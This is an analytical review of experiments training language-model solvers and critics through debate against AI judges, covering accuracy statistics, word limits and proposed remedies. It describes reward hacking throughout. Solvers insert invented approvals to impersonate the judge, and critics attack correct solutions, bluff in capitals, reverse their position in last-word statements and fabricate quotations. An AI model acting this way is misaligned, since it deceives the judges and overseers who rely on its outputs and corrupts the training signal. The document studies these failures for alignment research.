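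One exchange shows a critique working as intended. The problem asked for the smallest possible value of a product E(8 − E), where E is a sum built from three positive numbers. The solver found a lower limit for E of about 3.62 and used it to get an answer of about 15.86. In fewer than 100 words, the critic objected that no three positive numbers give that value of E. The judge checked this claim, found it correct and rejected the solution. The judge tried and failed to find the true minimum, which is about 15.97, but because of the critique it only had to check whether one value of E was possible.

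This fits the max-min account of how a critic helps. Kenton and colleagues suggest that more reliable verdicts let the solver keep learning mathematics for longer instead of persuasion. They say they do not know the exact mechanism, or why accuracy levelled off below that of RLVR.

The reward can stay stable while the solver and critic are both still improving, if they improve at the same pace. To check whether learning had settled, the researchers tested solvers from one point in training against critics from slightly earlier and later points. Later solvers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same solver until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently.

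The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycling that Irving and colleagues had worried about. However, each model faced only opponents from within 5% of the training run before or after its own point in training, so a slower cycle might not have shown up.

### How certain the two-point difference is

Kenton and colleagues report a probability of 0.9987 that debate has the higher peak accuracy. To get this figure, they pooled the validation answers from the best-scoring window of steps in each run. They then calculated a distribution for each protocol's true accuracy, treating every answer as an independent trial.

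Their lower bounds imply pools of about 6,600 answers for debate and 9,600 for direct judging. If these answers were independent, a difference of 2.11 percentage points would be about three times its standard error, which matches their probability of 0.9987. But the pools contain several attempts at the same problem, which tend to succeed or fail together, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes their probability overconfident.

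The size of the error depends on the number of attempts per problem, m, and on the correlation between them, ρ. A pool of n answers contains about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If each problem had eight attempts with a correlation of 0.5 (both numbers are invented), the pools would shrink by a factor of 4.5 and the probability would fall to about 0.92. Comparing the protocols problem by problem could recover some of the lost precision, since the difficulty of a problem affects both.

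Pooling also hides the variation between runs. The three direct-judging runs differed in their random seeds, while three of the four debate runs had different word limits and the fourth used another prompt. The researchers found that the debate runs had similar peaks and varied about as much as the direct-judging runs. The result did not depend on one word limit, which is reassuring, but seven runs are limited evidence. Even if all four debate runs had beaten all three direct-judging runs, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in 35.

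The way the researchers chose the peaks probably inflates them too. They used the same validation answers to find the best window and to measure accuracy in it, so a window with lucky answers was more likely to be chosen. This may favour debate, which stayed near its peak for longer and so had more windows to choose from. Debate also had only about half as many answers per run in each window, so luck had more effect on its measured accuracy.

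If debate had ten independent windows of equal true accuracy and direct judging had three, the best window's measured accuracy would exceed its true accuracy by roughly 1.6 percentage points for debate and 0.7 for direct judging. That 0.9-point difference would account for nearly half the reported advantage. Windows that share problems are not independent, so the real bias may be smaller. Measuring accuracy on a third set of problems would remove the bias.

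The 45% figure is even less certain because it also depends on a single RLVR run. The researchers expected RLVR to vary less between runs because its answer checker always gives the same answer the same reward, but they did not repeat the run. If another RLVR run peaked one percentage point higher, the share recovered would be 37%, and if it peaked one point lower, 57%. Even if every answer were independent, sampling error alone would give a 95% range of roughly 17% to 74%.

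These problems have little effect on the difference in shape between the curves. Accuracy fell under direct judging but held steady under debate, and a lucky choice of window could not have produced that difference.

### Could slower learning explain the stability?

The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep the two-player training stable, so each update moved the model's parameters less. Also, only half of each batch trained the solver. Debate might therefore look stable because its solver had not trained enough to learn to hack the judge.

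If learning is proportional to the learning rate and to the amount of solver data, a crude estimate is that the debate solver learned at an eighth of the baseline solver's speed. If both ran for the same number of steps, the debate solver finished with as much training as the baseline solver had after 12.5% of its run, or after 25% if only the learning rate matters. The 90% impersonation figure comes from a later point, 30% of the way through the baseline's run.

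A direct-judging run at the lower learning rate could have tested this, but Kenton and colleagues do not report one. Their results are some evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that debate only slowed the solver down, because accuracy would then have followed the same rise and decline as the baseline's over a longer period. Debate's accuracy peaked higher than the baseline's and stayed level for much longer in proportion to the time it took to rise. It levelled off about 40% of the way through training and held for the remaining 60%, whereas the baseline peaked quickly and then declined.

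The solvers' behaviour also counts slightly against it. If the debate solver was at a stage equivalent to 12.5% or 25% of the baseline run, we might expect to see at least the beginnings of the impersonation that became nearly universal in the baseline soon afterwards. Hacking can spread suddenly, though, so its absence is weak evidence.

Even without a critic, a lower learning rate might change the shape of the curve as well as slow training down, because smaller updates can lead a model to learn different things or settle at a slightly higher accuracy.

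Experiments on another kind of hacking show how much such settings can matter. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on programming problems whose tests had known loopholes. Across 325 runs, they recorded when at least half of the model's outputs exploited a loophole. With the same starting model, changing only the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem shifted this point markedly. More attempts made it come earlier.

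Repeated runs with identical settings also differed. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to estimate when hacking typically began in five others, their estimate was off by about 24% on average. These models exploited faulty tests, not a language-model judge, so the figure doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that three or four runs are too few for precise claims about how long debate delays hacking.

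To isolate the critic's effect, one could repeat the debate runs but hide the critique from the judge when it scores the solver. The critic would still train on the shared parameters, with its own reward from a separate set of verdicts, so the learning rate and the division of the batch would match those of debate. This control would also test whether practice at criticising solutions improves the model's mathematics, which could contribute to the higher peak even if critiques didn't help the judge.

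A longer debate run would also be useful. If accuracy held steady for eight times as many steps, slower learning would no longer plausibly explain the stability. For now, the experiment shows that the debate recipe as a whole outperformed the direct-judging recipe. The critic probably contributed, but we can't tell how much.

The solver's accuracy also collapsed in preliminary debate runs without word limits, which suggests that the lower learning rate was not enough by itself. However, those runs failed because the critic fooled the judge, so we can learn little from them about how a slowly trained solver would behave alone.

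### Two alternatives without a critic

The researchers tried two cheaper ways to make the judge harder to fool, and both did worse than ordinary direct judging.

One method was to show the judge two solutions to the same problem and have it pick the better one. The chosen solution received a reward of 1 and the other received 0. The researchers hoped that a correct solution would help the judge see what was wrong with an incorrect one. Instead, the solver learned to hack the judge faster. They found that this method trained the solver efficiently towards whatever the judge preferred, but that the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

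If a solver is right 70% of the time and its two attempts are independent, exactly one attempt is right in 42% of pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). In practice the share will be lower, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. In the other pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong, but the judge still has to choose a winner, so the reward goes to the solution that looks better.

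When Arnesen and colleagues' judge read two consultants side by side, one of them always argued for the correct answer. Google DeepMind's comparison of solutions did not guarantee that at least one solution was correct. It was also a preliminary test that used all the problems for training and kept none for validation.

The other alternative required the solver to write its solution as numbered steps, with a character limit on each, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. The researchers speculate that the solver used some of its capacity for formatting instead of mathematics.

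Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proofs about debate also rely on written-out steps, but in their setup a critic points out which step the judge should check. Without a critic, the judge has to find the bad step itself. Numbering the steps also does little to stop a solver from persuading the judge that every step is sound.

The baseline is more credible because two plausible improvements failed to beat it, but those two do not include other obvious candidates, such as a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. Kenton and colleagues argue that debate is more likely than constrained training or continual retraining of the reward model to keep working as models improve, because the critic improves along with the solver. They did not compare debate with either method.

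### Hacking generalises more easily than mathematics

To see how the amount of data affects hacking, the researchers repeated RLVR and direct judging on a random 20% of the training problems, keeping all other settings the same. In both cases, the reward on the training problems rose faster than with the full set.

RLVR with less data had clearly lower validation reward and accuracy than RLVR with the full set. The solver had learned things about the training problems that did not carry over to new ones. The smaller set also lowered direct judging's accuracy and slowed the rise in its validation reward after the initial period, but it reduced direct judging's reward less than RLVR's. Similarly, in the main runs, the gap between training and validation rewards was much larger for RLVR than for direct judging or debate.

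Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to convince or hack a judge generalises to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses may be much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. For example, a solver can include an invented approval in its solution to any problem, but knowing to subtract the numbers that are multiples of both 3 and 5 helps only with problems of a certain type.

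Memorisation is another possible explanation for the difference in the gaps. Under RLVR, a solver that memorises the answer to a training problem gets the full reward every time, which widens the gap between training and validation. A judge without the reference answer may reject a memorised answer or accept a wrong one, so the solver gains less by memorising. The gap would then be smaller under direct judging even if persuasion did not generalise especially well. The researchers say they do not yet understand why the gaps differ.

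The main direct-judging runs give better evidence that hacking generalises. On validation problems, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, so its ways of fooling the judge also worked on problems it had never seen. To compare this with how well mathematical skill generalises, one could train solvers on problem sets of different sizes, then measure both the solver's accuracy and the judge's false-positive rate on new problems.

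If the researchers are right, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect how the solver behaves on all the others. Removing most of those problems from the training set might then do little good, because the solver could learn the same trick from the ones that remained.

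## When the critic learns to fool the judge

A critic that earns 1 − r gains from every rejection, even when the solution is correct. Two research teams trained such critics against language-model judges, and both found that the critics learned to win with empty objections. The solver kept improving in one experiment, but in the other its accuracy collapsed until the researchers limited the critic to 150 words.

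### Why attacking correct answers pays

Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, and suppose the judge rejects every wrong one. A critic that concedes whenever the solution is correct earns 1 − p on average. A critic that attacks every solution, and persuades the judge to reject a share s of the correct ones, earns

$$(1-p)+ps$$

If s is 0.2 and half the solutions are correct, attacking every solution raises the critic's average reward from 0.50 to 0.60. If 90% are correct, it raises the reward from 0.10 to 0.28. The incentive to attack correct solutions therefore grows as the solver improves, while the critic gets less practice at finding real flaws.

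When DeepMind's training compares critiques of a correct solution, an objection that gets even one of the judge's eight votes receives more reward than a concession that gets none. The judge is frozen and evaluates each exchange separately, so it can't learn to discount a critic that keeps raising false alarms, as a person might.

Kenton and colleagues found that instructions did not counteract this incentive. Their usual prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise a wrong one only for the error that changed its answer. Another prompt asked for the strongest evidence against the solution and told the critic never to suggest that it was correct. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, and they learned the same adversarial, nitpicking style under both prompts. Only one of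 the four debate runs used the second prompt, and the critics' style was described from a partly automated reading of transcripts. Still, we would expect the reward to make concessions rare even when the prompt tells critics to confirm correct solutions.

### A better solver and a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in which the critic fooled the judge more often as training went on. Wells and colleagues used the harder problems from MATH, a public collection of competition mathematics. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model, as both solver and critic. The judge was either a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the Qwen model without this training.

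In the two-turn version, the solver writes a solution and the critic responds. The four-turn version adds a reply from the solver and a final statement from the critic, so the critic speaks last in both. The researchers compared both versions with RLVR, which they expected to be an upper bound on performance, and with a solver that faced the judge alone, which they expected to be a lower bound. They call the solver-only setup "consultancy", but it corresponds to direct judging in the DeepMind experiment. They thought the weak judge's verdicts would be too noisy for an unopposed solver to learn much from, and that the solver might learn to exploit the judge's biases.

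The solver's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate versions finished between the floor and the ceiling, as the researchers had hoped. With the Qwen judge, the results of the four protocols were hard to tell apart. That judge could already distinguish correct from wrong solutions almost perfectly at the start of training, so the critic had little to add.

The judge's verdicts got worse at the same time. In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser degree.

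Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It repeatedly called solutions incomplete or inadequate as proofs without identifying a wrong step. In the four-turn version, it also learned to agree with the solution in its first critique and then denounce it in its final statement. Because the solver could not reply to the final statement, it never had a chance to answer the criticism.

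Wells and colleagues think the critic behaves this way because the game gives it no incentive to be honest and lets it speak last. They expect similar results with other models and tasks because the pattern appeared with both judges. That is suggestive, but both judges faced the same trained model on the same kind of problem.

A solver can still improve against a critic that condemns every solution in the same terms, because the critic may lower the scores of correct and wrong solutions without changing which is higher.

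The evidence that debate beat direct judging is weak. The published curves come from one random seed. The researchers acknowledge that they were to some extent aiming for a positive result and worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the baseline. They also did little to improve the Llama judge's prompt, and they told the debaters to seek the truth without testing how much that instruction contributed. These objections apply less to the evidence of judge hacking, which appeared despite the researchers' efforts to make debate work.

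Wells and colleagues also capped each piece of text at 768 tokens, including the private reasoning. Kenton and colleagues believe the reason was that the Qwen model could already solve and judge most MATH problems, so it had little to learn without a limit. Under a tight cap, the solver might gain accuracy partly by learning to fit its work within the limit. This would not explain why some protocols did better than others, but it makes the overall rise in accuracy less informative about training on problems that are hard for the model.

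Best-of-N, a test that uses less compute, might have missed the critic's behaviour. It selects critiques separately for each question, so it cannot show a model learning one tactic that works on all of them. Arcadia Alignment acknowledge this limitation in their own best-of-N experiments and warn that reinforcement learning might select for such tactics.

### What word limits fix and what they cost

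In DeepMind's preliminary runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and soon won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's wins to verbosity bias, the judge's tendency to favour longer text.

A critic that nearly always wins leaves the solver with little to learn from. Suppose each of the judge's votes has a 4% chance of accepting a correct solution and a 2% chance of accepting a wrong one. With eight votes per solution, about 72% of correct solutions and 85% of wrong ones get zero reward. If the solver writes equal numbers of both, a third of the accepting votes go to wrong solutions. This would explain why learning slows, but not necessarily why accuracy falls. Accuracy may have fallen because the solver started to learn whatever features helped a solution survive the critic's attacks, even if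 they had nothing to do with mathematics.

It is unclear why Wells and colleagues saw no such collapse. Their 768-token cap, which allows several hundred words, may have limited how far the critic could exploit length. Their training may also have been too short for a collapse to appear, since their cost estimate assumes runs of only 100 steps.

Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words largely stopped the critic from dominating the DeepMind game. But a word limit only leaves less room for manipulation and doesn't remove the critic's incentive to manipulate the judge. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, although the solver's accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues describe critiques that used bold type and capital letters to demand a verdict against the solver because of a supposedly catastrophic flaw.

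The judge could often resist a bluff under these limits. One problem asked for every x that makes log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. Writing y for log₂ x, the solver required the square of the middle term to equal the product of the other two, which gives

$$\left(1+\frac y2\right)^2=\frac{y(y+2)}{3}$$

and therefore y = 6 or y = −2, so x is 64 or 1/4. The solver also checked separately that the first term could not be zero. The critic claimed that this check contradicted the rest of the argument and that other solutions might exist. The judge worked through the algebra, found no contradiction and accepted the answer. A solver with a complete derivation can survive this kind of attack as long as the judge checks the mathematics.

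Some real flaws take more than 150 words to explain. A critic might need to work through a counterexample or show that two distant steps conflict. If it has room only to assert the flaw, a valid critique will look much like a bluff. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the judge could then miss subtle errors. The solver's peak accuracy was similar under all three limits, which suggests that the word limit did little harm on competition problems. But a limit that suits a short solution could be too tight for a review of a large program.

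They expect debate training with current models and protocols to end in judge hacking unless something restrains the players. They would prefer a stronger judge or a better protocol to a permanent limit.

### Knowing the truth and convincing the judge

The critic's reward in the DeepMind debate runs levelled off early. To test whether the critic could do better, Kenton and colleagues ran two experiments in which they froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the correct answers.

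| Run | When the critic earned a reward |
|---|---|
| B-judge | Its own assessment of the solution was right |
| B-convince | The frozen judge reached the right verdict after reading its argument |

In B-judge, the critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, including on new problems. In B-convince, the critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

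So the model had the latent ability to recognise many correct solutions, and its spurious critiques in ordinary debate may not come from ignorance. Debate never rewards it for saying that a solution is right. But B-convince shows that changing the critic's reward would not be enough, because even an honest and well-informed critic still has to persuade the judge.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too noisy or too unresponsive to critiques. If the judge votes the same way whatever the critic writes, all critiques of a solution earn the same reward, and training can't favor one over another. Noise can hide smaller effects. When each vote is close to 50/50, the average of eight votes has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so a critique that raises the chance of a correct verdict by five percentage points will often score lower than one that has no effect.

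The two rewards measure different things, so we can't calculate how much harder persuasion is by comparing the curves. The researchers did not study the transcripts from these runs in detail, so they don't know whether the critic tried good arguments that failed or never found any. Both runs used known answers for the reward, so neither offers a solution for tasks that lack them.

### Does a dishonest critic matter?

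Kenton and colleagues accept a lying critic because developers would keep only the solver's first response. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the best case possible whatever the truth. On this view, an unfair critic makes training conservative because it forces the solver to write solutions that can withstand any attack. The results of Wells and colleagues give this some support, since their solver improved while the judge wrongly rejected more of its work.

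DeepMind's runs without word limits show that this argument can fail completely. Even the critics with word limits fell short of the attorney ideal, and the researchers regard hacking in the later turns as one of the method's main drawbacks.

A subtler problem arises if the correct answers that the critic gets the judge to reject are mostly of certain kinds. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studied how a judge's mistakes affect the model trained on its verdicts. The mistakes that carried over to new questions were systematic rejections of correct answers. When the judge tended to reject a certain kind of correct answer, the trained model began refusing to give answers of that kind, even when it was capable of giving them. Using a panel of judges did not help if its members shared the same bias.

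That study concerned a judge's own doubts, but a critic could create similar ones. A critic that criticizes every solution in the same words gives the solver no pattern to learn, which may be why the solver in the Wells experiment was unharmed. But if a critic regularly persuades the judge to distrust short proofs, the solver could learn to avoid them. Measuring the judge's rejection rate separately for different types of correct solution would help detect this.

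The critic and the solver also share parameters in the DeepMind experiment. Kenton and colleagues argue for debate partly because rewarding an AI system for getting around its users' intentions could encourage a general belief that the ends justify the means. The same concern applies to rewarding a model for bluffing as a critic, because the developer will deploy that model as the solver. The solver did not start impersonating the judge in the debate runs, which is mildly reassuring, but the researchers leave tests of deception and other alignment-relevant behaviour to future work. They could train the critic as a separate model, but this would double the memory needed for parameters.

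Honesty matters more if the developer also wants to use debate after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest occasionally running a full debate on a deployed model's work to catch bad behaviour. A critic that objects to everything would help little here, because its objections would not show which work needed attention.

### Proposed remedies

| Remedy | Tested in training? | Result |
|---|---|---|
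| Word limit for the critic | Yes | Solver's accuracy stable at limits up to 150 words |
| Instruction to be honest | Yes | Critic became adversarial anyway |
| Allowing a draw | In preliminary runs | No better than direct judging |
| General warnings in the judge's prompt | Yes, with word limits | Critic still sometimes dominated at 150 words |
| Penalty for spurious critiques | No | – |
| Simultaneous final statements | No | – |
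| Specific checking rules for the judge | No | – |

Wells and colleagues propose a large penalty for the critic whenever the solver can show that a critique is spurious. Someone still has to check the solver's claims, because a solver that gains from calling critiques spurious will do so every time. If the judge does the checking, the penalty may be applied too rarely, because the critic has just fooled that same judge.

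The size of the penalty matters too. Let g be the reward that a critic gains from a spurious critique and q the chance that it incurs the penalty for one. Let G be the gain from a valid critique and w the chance of a wrongful penalty. A penalty c discourages spurious critiques without discouraging valid ones if

$$\frac gq<c<\frac Gw$$

For example, if g = 0.2, q = 0.5, G = 0.5 and w = 0.2, the penalty must lie between 0.4 and 2.5. A smaller penalty would still reward bluffing on average, and a larger one would discourage the critic from reporting real errors. This range could disappear during training if the critic learned to write bluffs that were more persuasive or harder to expose.

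Another way to enforce honesty is to check the critic's objection. *RLAC* (2025) trains models on free-form writing and similar tasks. The critic names a specific property that the answer probably lacks, an external validator decides whether the answer has it, and that decision is used to train both the critic and the model that wrote the answer. If the validator judges correctly, the critic gets no reward for an invented objection. This design works better for a claim like "the solution counts 15 twice" than for a complaint that an argument lacks rigour, and it depends on the validator not being fooled.

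The second proposal from Wells and colleagues is for both sides to give their final statements simultaneously, so that neither can wait for the other to finish and then change its position. The critic could still reverse itself in its final statement, but the solver would make its closing case at the same time. However, changing who speaks last would not stop the critic from seeing the solution before attacking it. Kenton and colleagues consider this the critic's main advantage, because it can adapt its attack to the solution while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack.

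Kenton and colleagues also suggest better rules for the judge. Their prompt already warned the judge about persuasive language and critics who look for flaws even in correct solutions, but more specific instructions might work better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends that the judge compare the solver's account of the problem with the critic's before deciding, or name the check that would best distinguish them. It also recommends rewarding critics for claims that the judge can test, such as an input on which a program fails, because many bad verdicts came from the judge treating unverified claims as verified.

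Wells and colleagues do not know whether such changes would together make the protocol robust or whether each would lead the critic to a subtler trick. A reward scheme that looks right in theory may also behave differently in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report misaligned incentives in a reinforcement-learning test of prover–estimator debate, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

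## What the critic must add: judge strength, extra rounds and critic training

Word limits and penalties can restrain a critic, but the critic is useful only if it points out something the judge would otherwise miss. That depends on how well the critic and the judge can each recognise a wrong answer, and on how the judge responds to objections. Experiments from 2026 conflict on whether the solver should be able to reply and whether the critic needs any training.

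### When a critique improves the verdict

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested critics without training them. They used five pairs of models, in which the stronger model played both the solver and the critic and the weaker one was the judge. Three pairs worked on 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+. The other two worked on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it exactly to a new grid. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the solver defended its own answer unopposed.

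They scored the judge's verdicts by macro-F1. This measure gives one score to the judge's acceptances and another to its rejections, then averages them:

$$\text{macro-F1}=\frac12\left(\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}+\frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN}\right)$$

Macro-F1 separates the two judges compared earlier, which were both right 80% of the time. The judge that agreed with every answer scores 0.44 because it scores zero on rejections, while the one that rejected 12 of the 20 wrong answers scores 0.71.

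Debate raised macro-F1 in three pairs and made no detectable difference in the other two. The table gives the gain in points (hundredths of macro-F1). The last two columns show how often the critic misjudged a solution and how often the judge did when it read only the answer.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (95% interval) | Critic's errors | Judge's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
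| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 11% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 9% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 22% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 20% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 24% | 25% |

Debate helped only where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. It was not enough for the stronger model to be better at checking solutions than at finding them, since this was true in every pair, including the two where debate had no effect.

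The judge also has to check the critic's claims. Claude Opus read sampled transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done any of its own checking before reaching a correct verdict. In the three pairs that gained, the judge had checked in at least 91% of the sampled debates. The gpt-oss judge checked 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% of the time in debate, and the smallest Qwen judge fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

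Two programming problems show the difference. In one, the program must build a tree that has a given number of nodes and whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the solver's program also accepted requests for 3 or 4. Without the critic, the larger Qwen judge tried only the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge made up a new test, saw the program fail and rejected it.

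In the other problem, the program printed 4 for an input of 0 when the right answer was 1. The critic pointed out this input, but the gpt-oss judge replied that the program had a special case for 0. The program had no such case, and the judge accepted it as correct with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the comparison can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. Those two pairs also had the smallest judges. Elasky and colleagues say their data rule out gains larger than about three to five points for those pairs, but not smaller ones. Nobody compared the reviewer's labels with a person's, and one of the judges it reviewed was also an Opus model.

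### Changing only the judge

A test by Elasky and colleagues provides better evidence for the first condition. They kept the transcripts from the larger Qwen pair and replaced the judge with the 122-billion-parameter model. Macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 in debate, so the gain from debate shrank from 14 points to 3. The problems and arguments were the same, so the critic must have mattered less because the new judge could find more of the flaws itself.

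The judge's instructions had a similar effect. The original prompt told it to distrust the solver's defence and construct its own tests. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions, the smaller judge did better in consultancy and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points, which they consider the more reliable estimate.

The sceptical instructions had apparently led the judge to report bugs that didn't exist. In one case, it reported that a program would overwrite the last item in a list by using −1 as an index, although the previous line prevented this. But the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because it more often gave its verdict in an unreadable format. One set of checking rules may therefore not suit every judge.

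Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and the judge on a small labelled sample before relying on debate. One test would not be enough for training, because the solver, the critic and the judge's error rates can all change. Someone would have to repeat the test during training, using new solutions with trustworthy labels.

### Which errors the critic removes

In the three pairs that gained, debate helped mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions than in consultancy. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge accepted about 61% of wrong solutions in consultancy and 33% in debate. Accepting wrong solutions is the error that matters most for reward hacking, because it rewards the solver for being wrong.

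However, the usual baseline for training is a judge that scores the solver's answer directly, without the further defence that consultancy adds. A defence can make the judge more lenient. The next table gives wrong acceptances and then wrong rejections, each as a percentage of all solutions.

| Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
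| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 9.2 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 19.2 / 0.8 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 14.9 / 3.2 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 11.1 / 11.4 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

When the Opus judge read the answer alone, it accepted 65% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. With a critique, it accepted nearly all correct solutions and about half of the wrong ones, which doubled the difference between the two rates from about 25 to 50 percentage points. Before any training, the critique therefore strengthened the incentive to answer correctly, even though more wrong answers would have earned a reward.

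The critics in this experiment had no reason to attack correct solutions, because their instructions said they would win by agreeing with a correct solution and lose by rejecting one. A commenter on the researchers' forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that this was a "scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial.

This makes it harder to apply the results to training. A judge can learn a lot from whether a well-informed critic agrees with an answer. But a critic rewarded with 1 − r learns to object to nearly everything, so the judge learns little from the fact that it objects. The judge then has to rely on the content of the objections, and the slow progress in DeepMind's B-convince run suggests this may not be enough.

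The choice of tasks may also have favoured debate, because Elasky and colleagues got their positive results on tasks that they chose after debate had failed on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench. There, debate raised the judge's false-positive rate from 30%, when the judge read the answer alone, to 90%. They attribute this to faulty tests, and a mostly automated review found problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. In one task, the instructions said to include both the first and the last day, which gives ten entries for 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. They had good reason to leave out such tasks, and a later version of their post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, lists other datasets that they abandoned for poor labels.

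### Letting the solver reply

In all three pairs that benefited, a single critique helped about as much as a full debate. The judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases with or without the later speeches. On the programming problems, a full debate between the larger Qwen models used about twice as many tokens as a single critique (60,300 versus 30,600).

A reply can help a correct solution only if the critique has led the judge to reject it. The table shows that after one critique, the judges in these pairs wrongly rejected only 0% to 3.4% of all solutions. The critics rarely made false objections, so replies had almost no wrong rejections to correct.

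Replies mostly made the weakest judge more lenient. They changed 104 of its 988 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection. The judge accepted more correct solutions and more wrong ones, and its macro-F1 did not improve.

Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that letting the solver reply to critiques was useful in training when the judge was weak. They weakened the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, by turning off its reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. They then trained solvers with no critic, with one critique, and with a critique followed by the solver's reply. The reply earned the same reward as the original solution, and both the critique and the reply had a word limit.

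Judge MCC held up best with the reply, less well with the critique alone and worst with no critic, and the solver's accuracy followed the same order. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched that of a solver trained with one critique and the normal judge. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the reply gave no advantage.

Their transcripts suggest why. When the weakened judge read only a critique, the critic won mostly by making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easy to sway. Letting the solver reply gave it a chance to expose these falsehoods. The solver also learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

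This can reconcile the two experiments. Replies help little when critics are mostly accurate or the judge can recognize a bluff, but they may matter when training has taught the critic to bluff and the judge is too weak to notice. One could test this by giving the same judge honest critiques and trained critics' bluffs, with and without a reply.

In the DeepMind comparison, the program trains one randomly chosen turn at a time, so adding a reply cuts the share of each batch that trains the original solution from a half to a third. Some of the extra stability could therefore come from slower learning, though that does not easily explain the higher accuracy.

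Arcadia Alignment found that the effect of replies also depends on the task. They used best-of-N selection instead of training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the solver and critic and several weaker models as judges. Replies made the selected solutions more accurate on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and on ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. On miniF2F problems, which require a proof in the formal language Lean, replies raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy.

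To check whether the extra text alone explained the gains, Arcadia Alignment let the solver think for as long as the longest critique and reply combined. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the proofs. Arcadia Alignment suggests that the proofs depend more on long reasoning by the solver.

Another possible reason is that the judge can check some replies more easily than others. It can follow a program's steps on a small input, but it often can't tell by reading whether a proof step will satisfy the Lean checker or whether a theorem cited from the library exists. A confident reply could then help a wrong proof as much as a correct one. A program can check Lean proofs, so nobody needs debate to judge them. The result is still a warning for tasks that have no such program, though a tentative one because the main experiments covered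 only 28 questions.

### Nested best-of-N

Arcadia Alignment mainly asked whether the critic has to improve along with the solver. To study this without training, they built a tree of possible exchanges for each question by sampling 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longer version, 20 replies to each critique. At the end of every branch, the judge gave a probability that the solution was correct.

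They could now calculate how a stronger solver or critic would choose among these branches. Suppose a player draws n items at random from a pool of N, with replacement, and keeps the one that scores best for it. The item in position k, counting up from the worst, is the one it keeps with probability

$$\left(\frac kN\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

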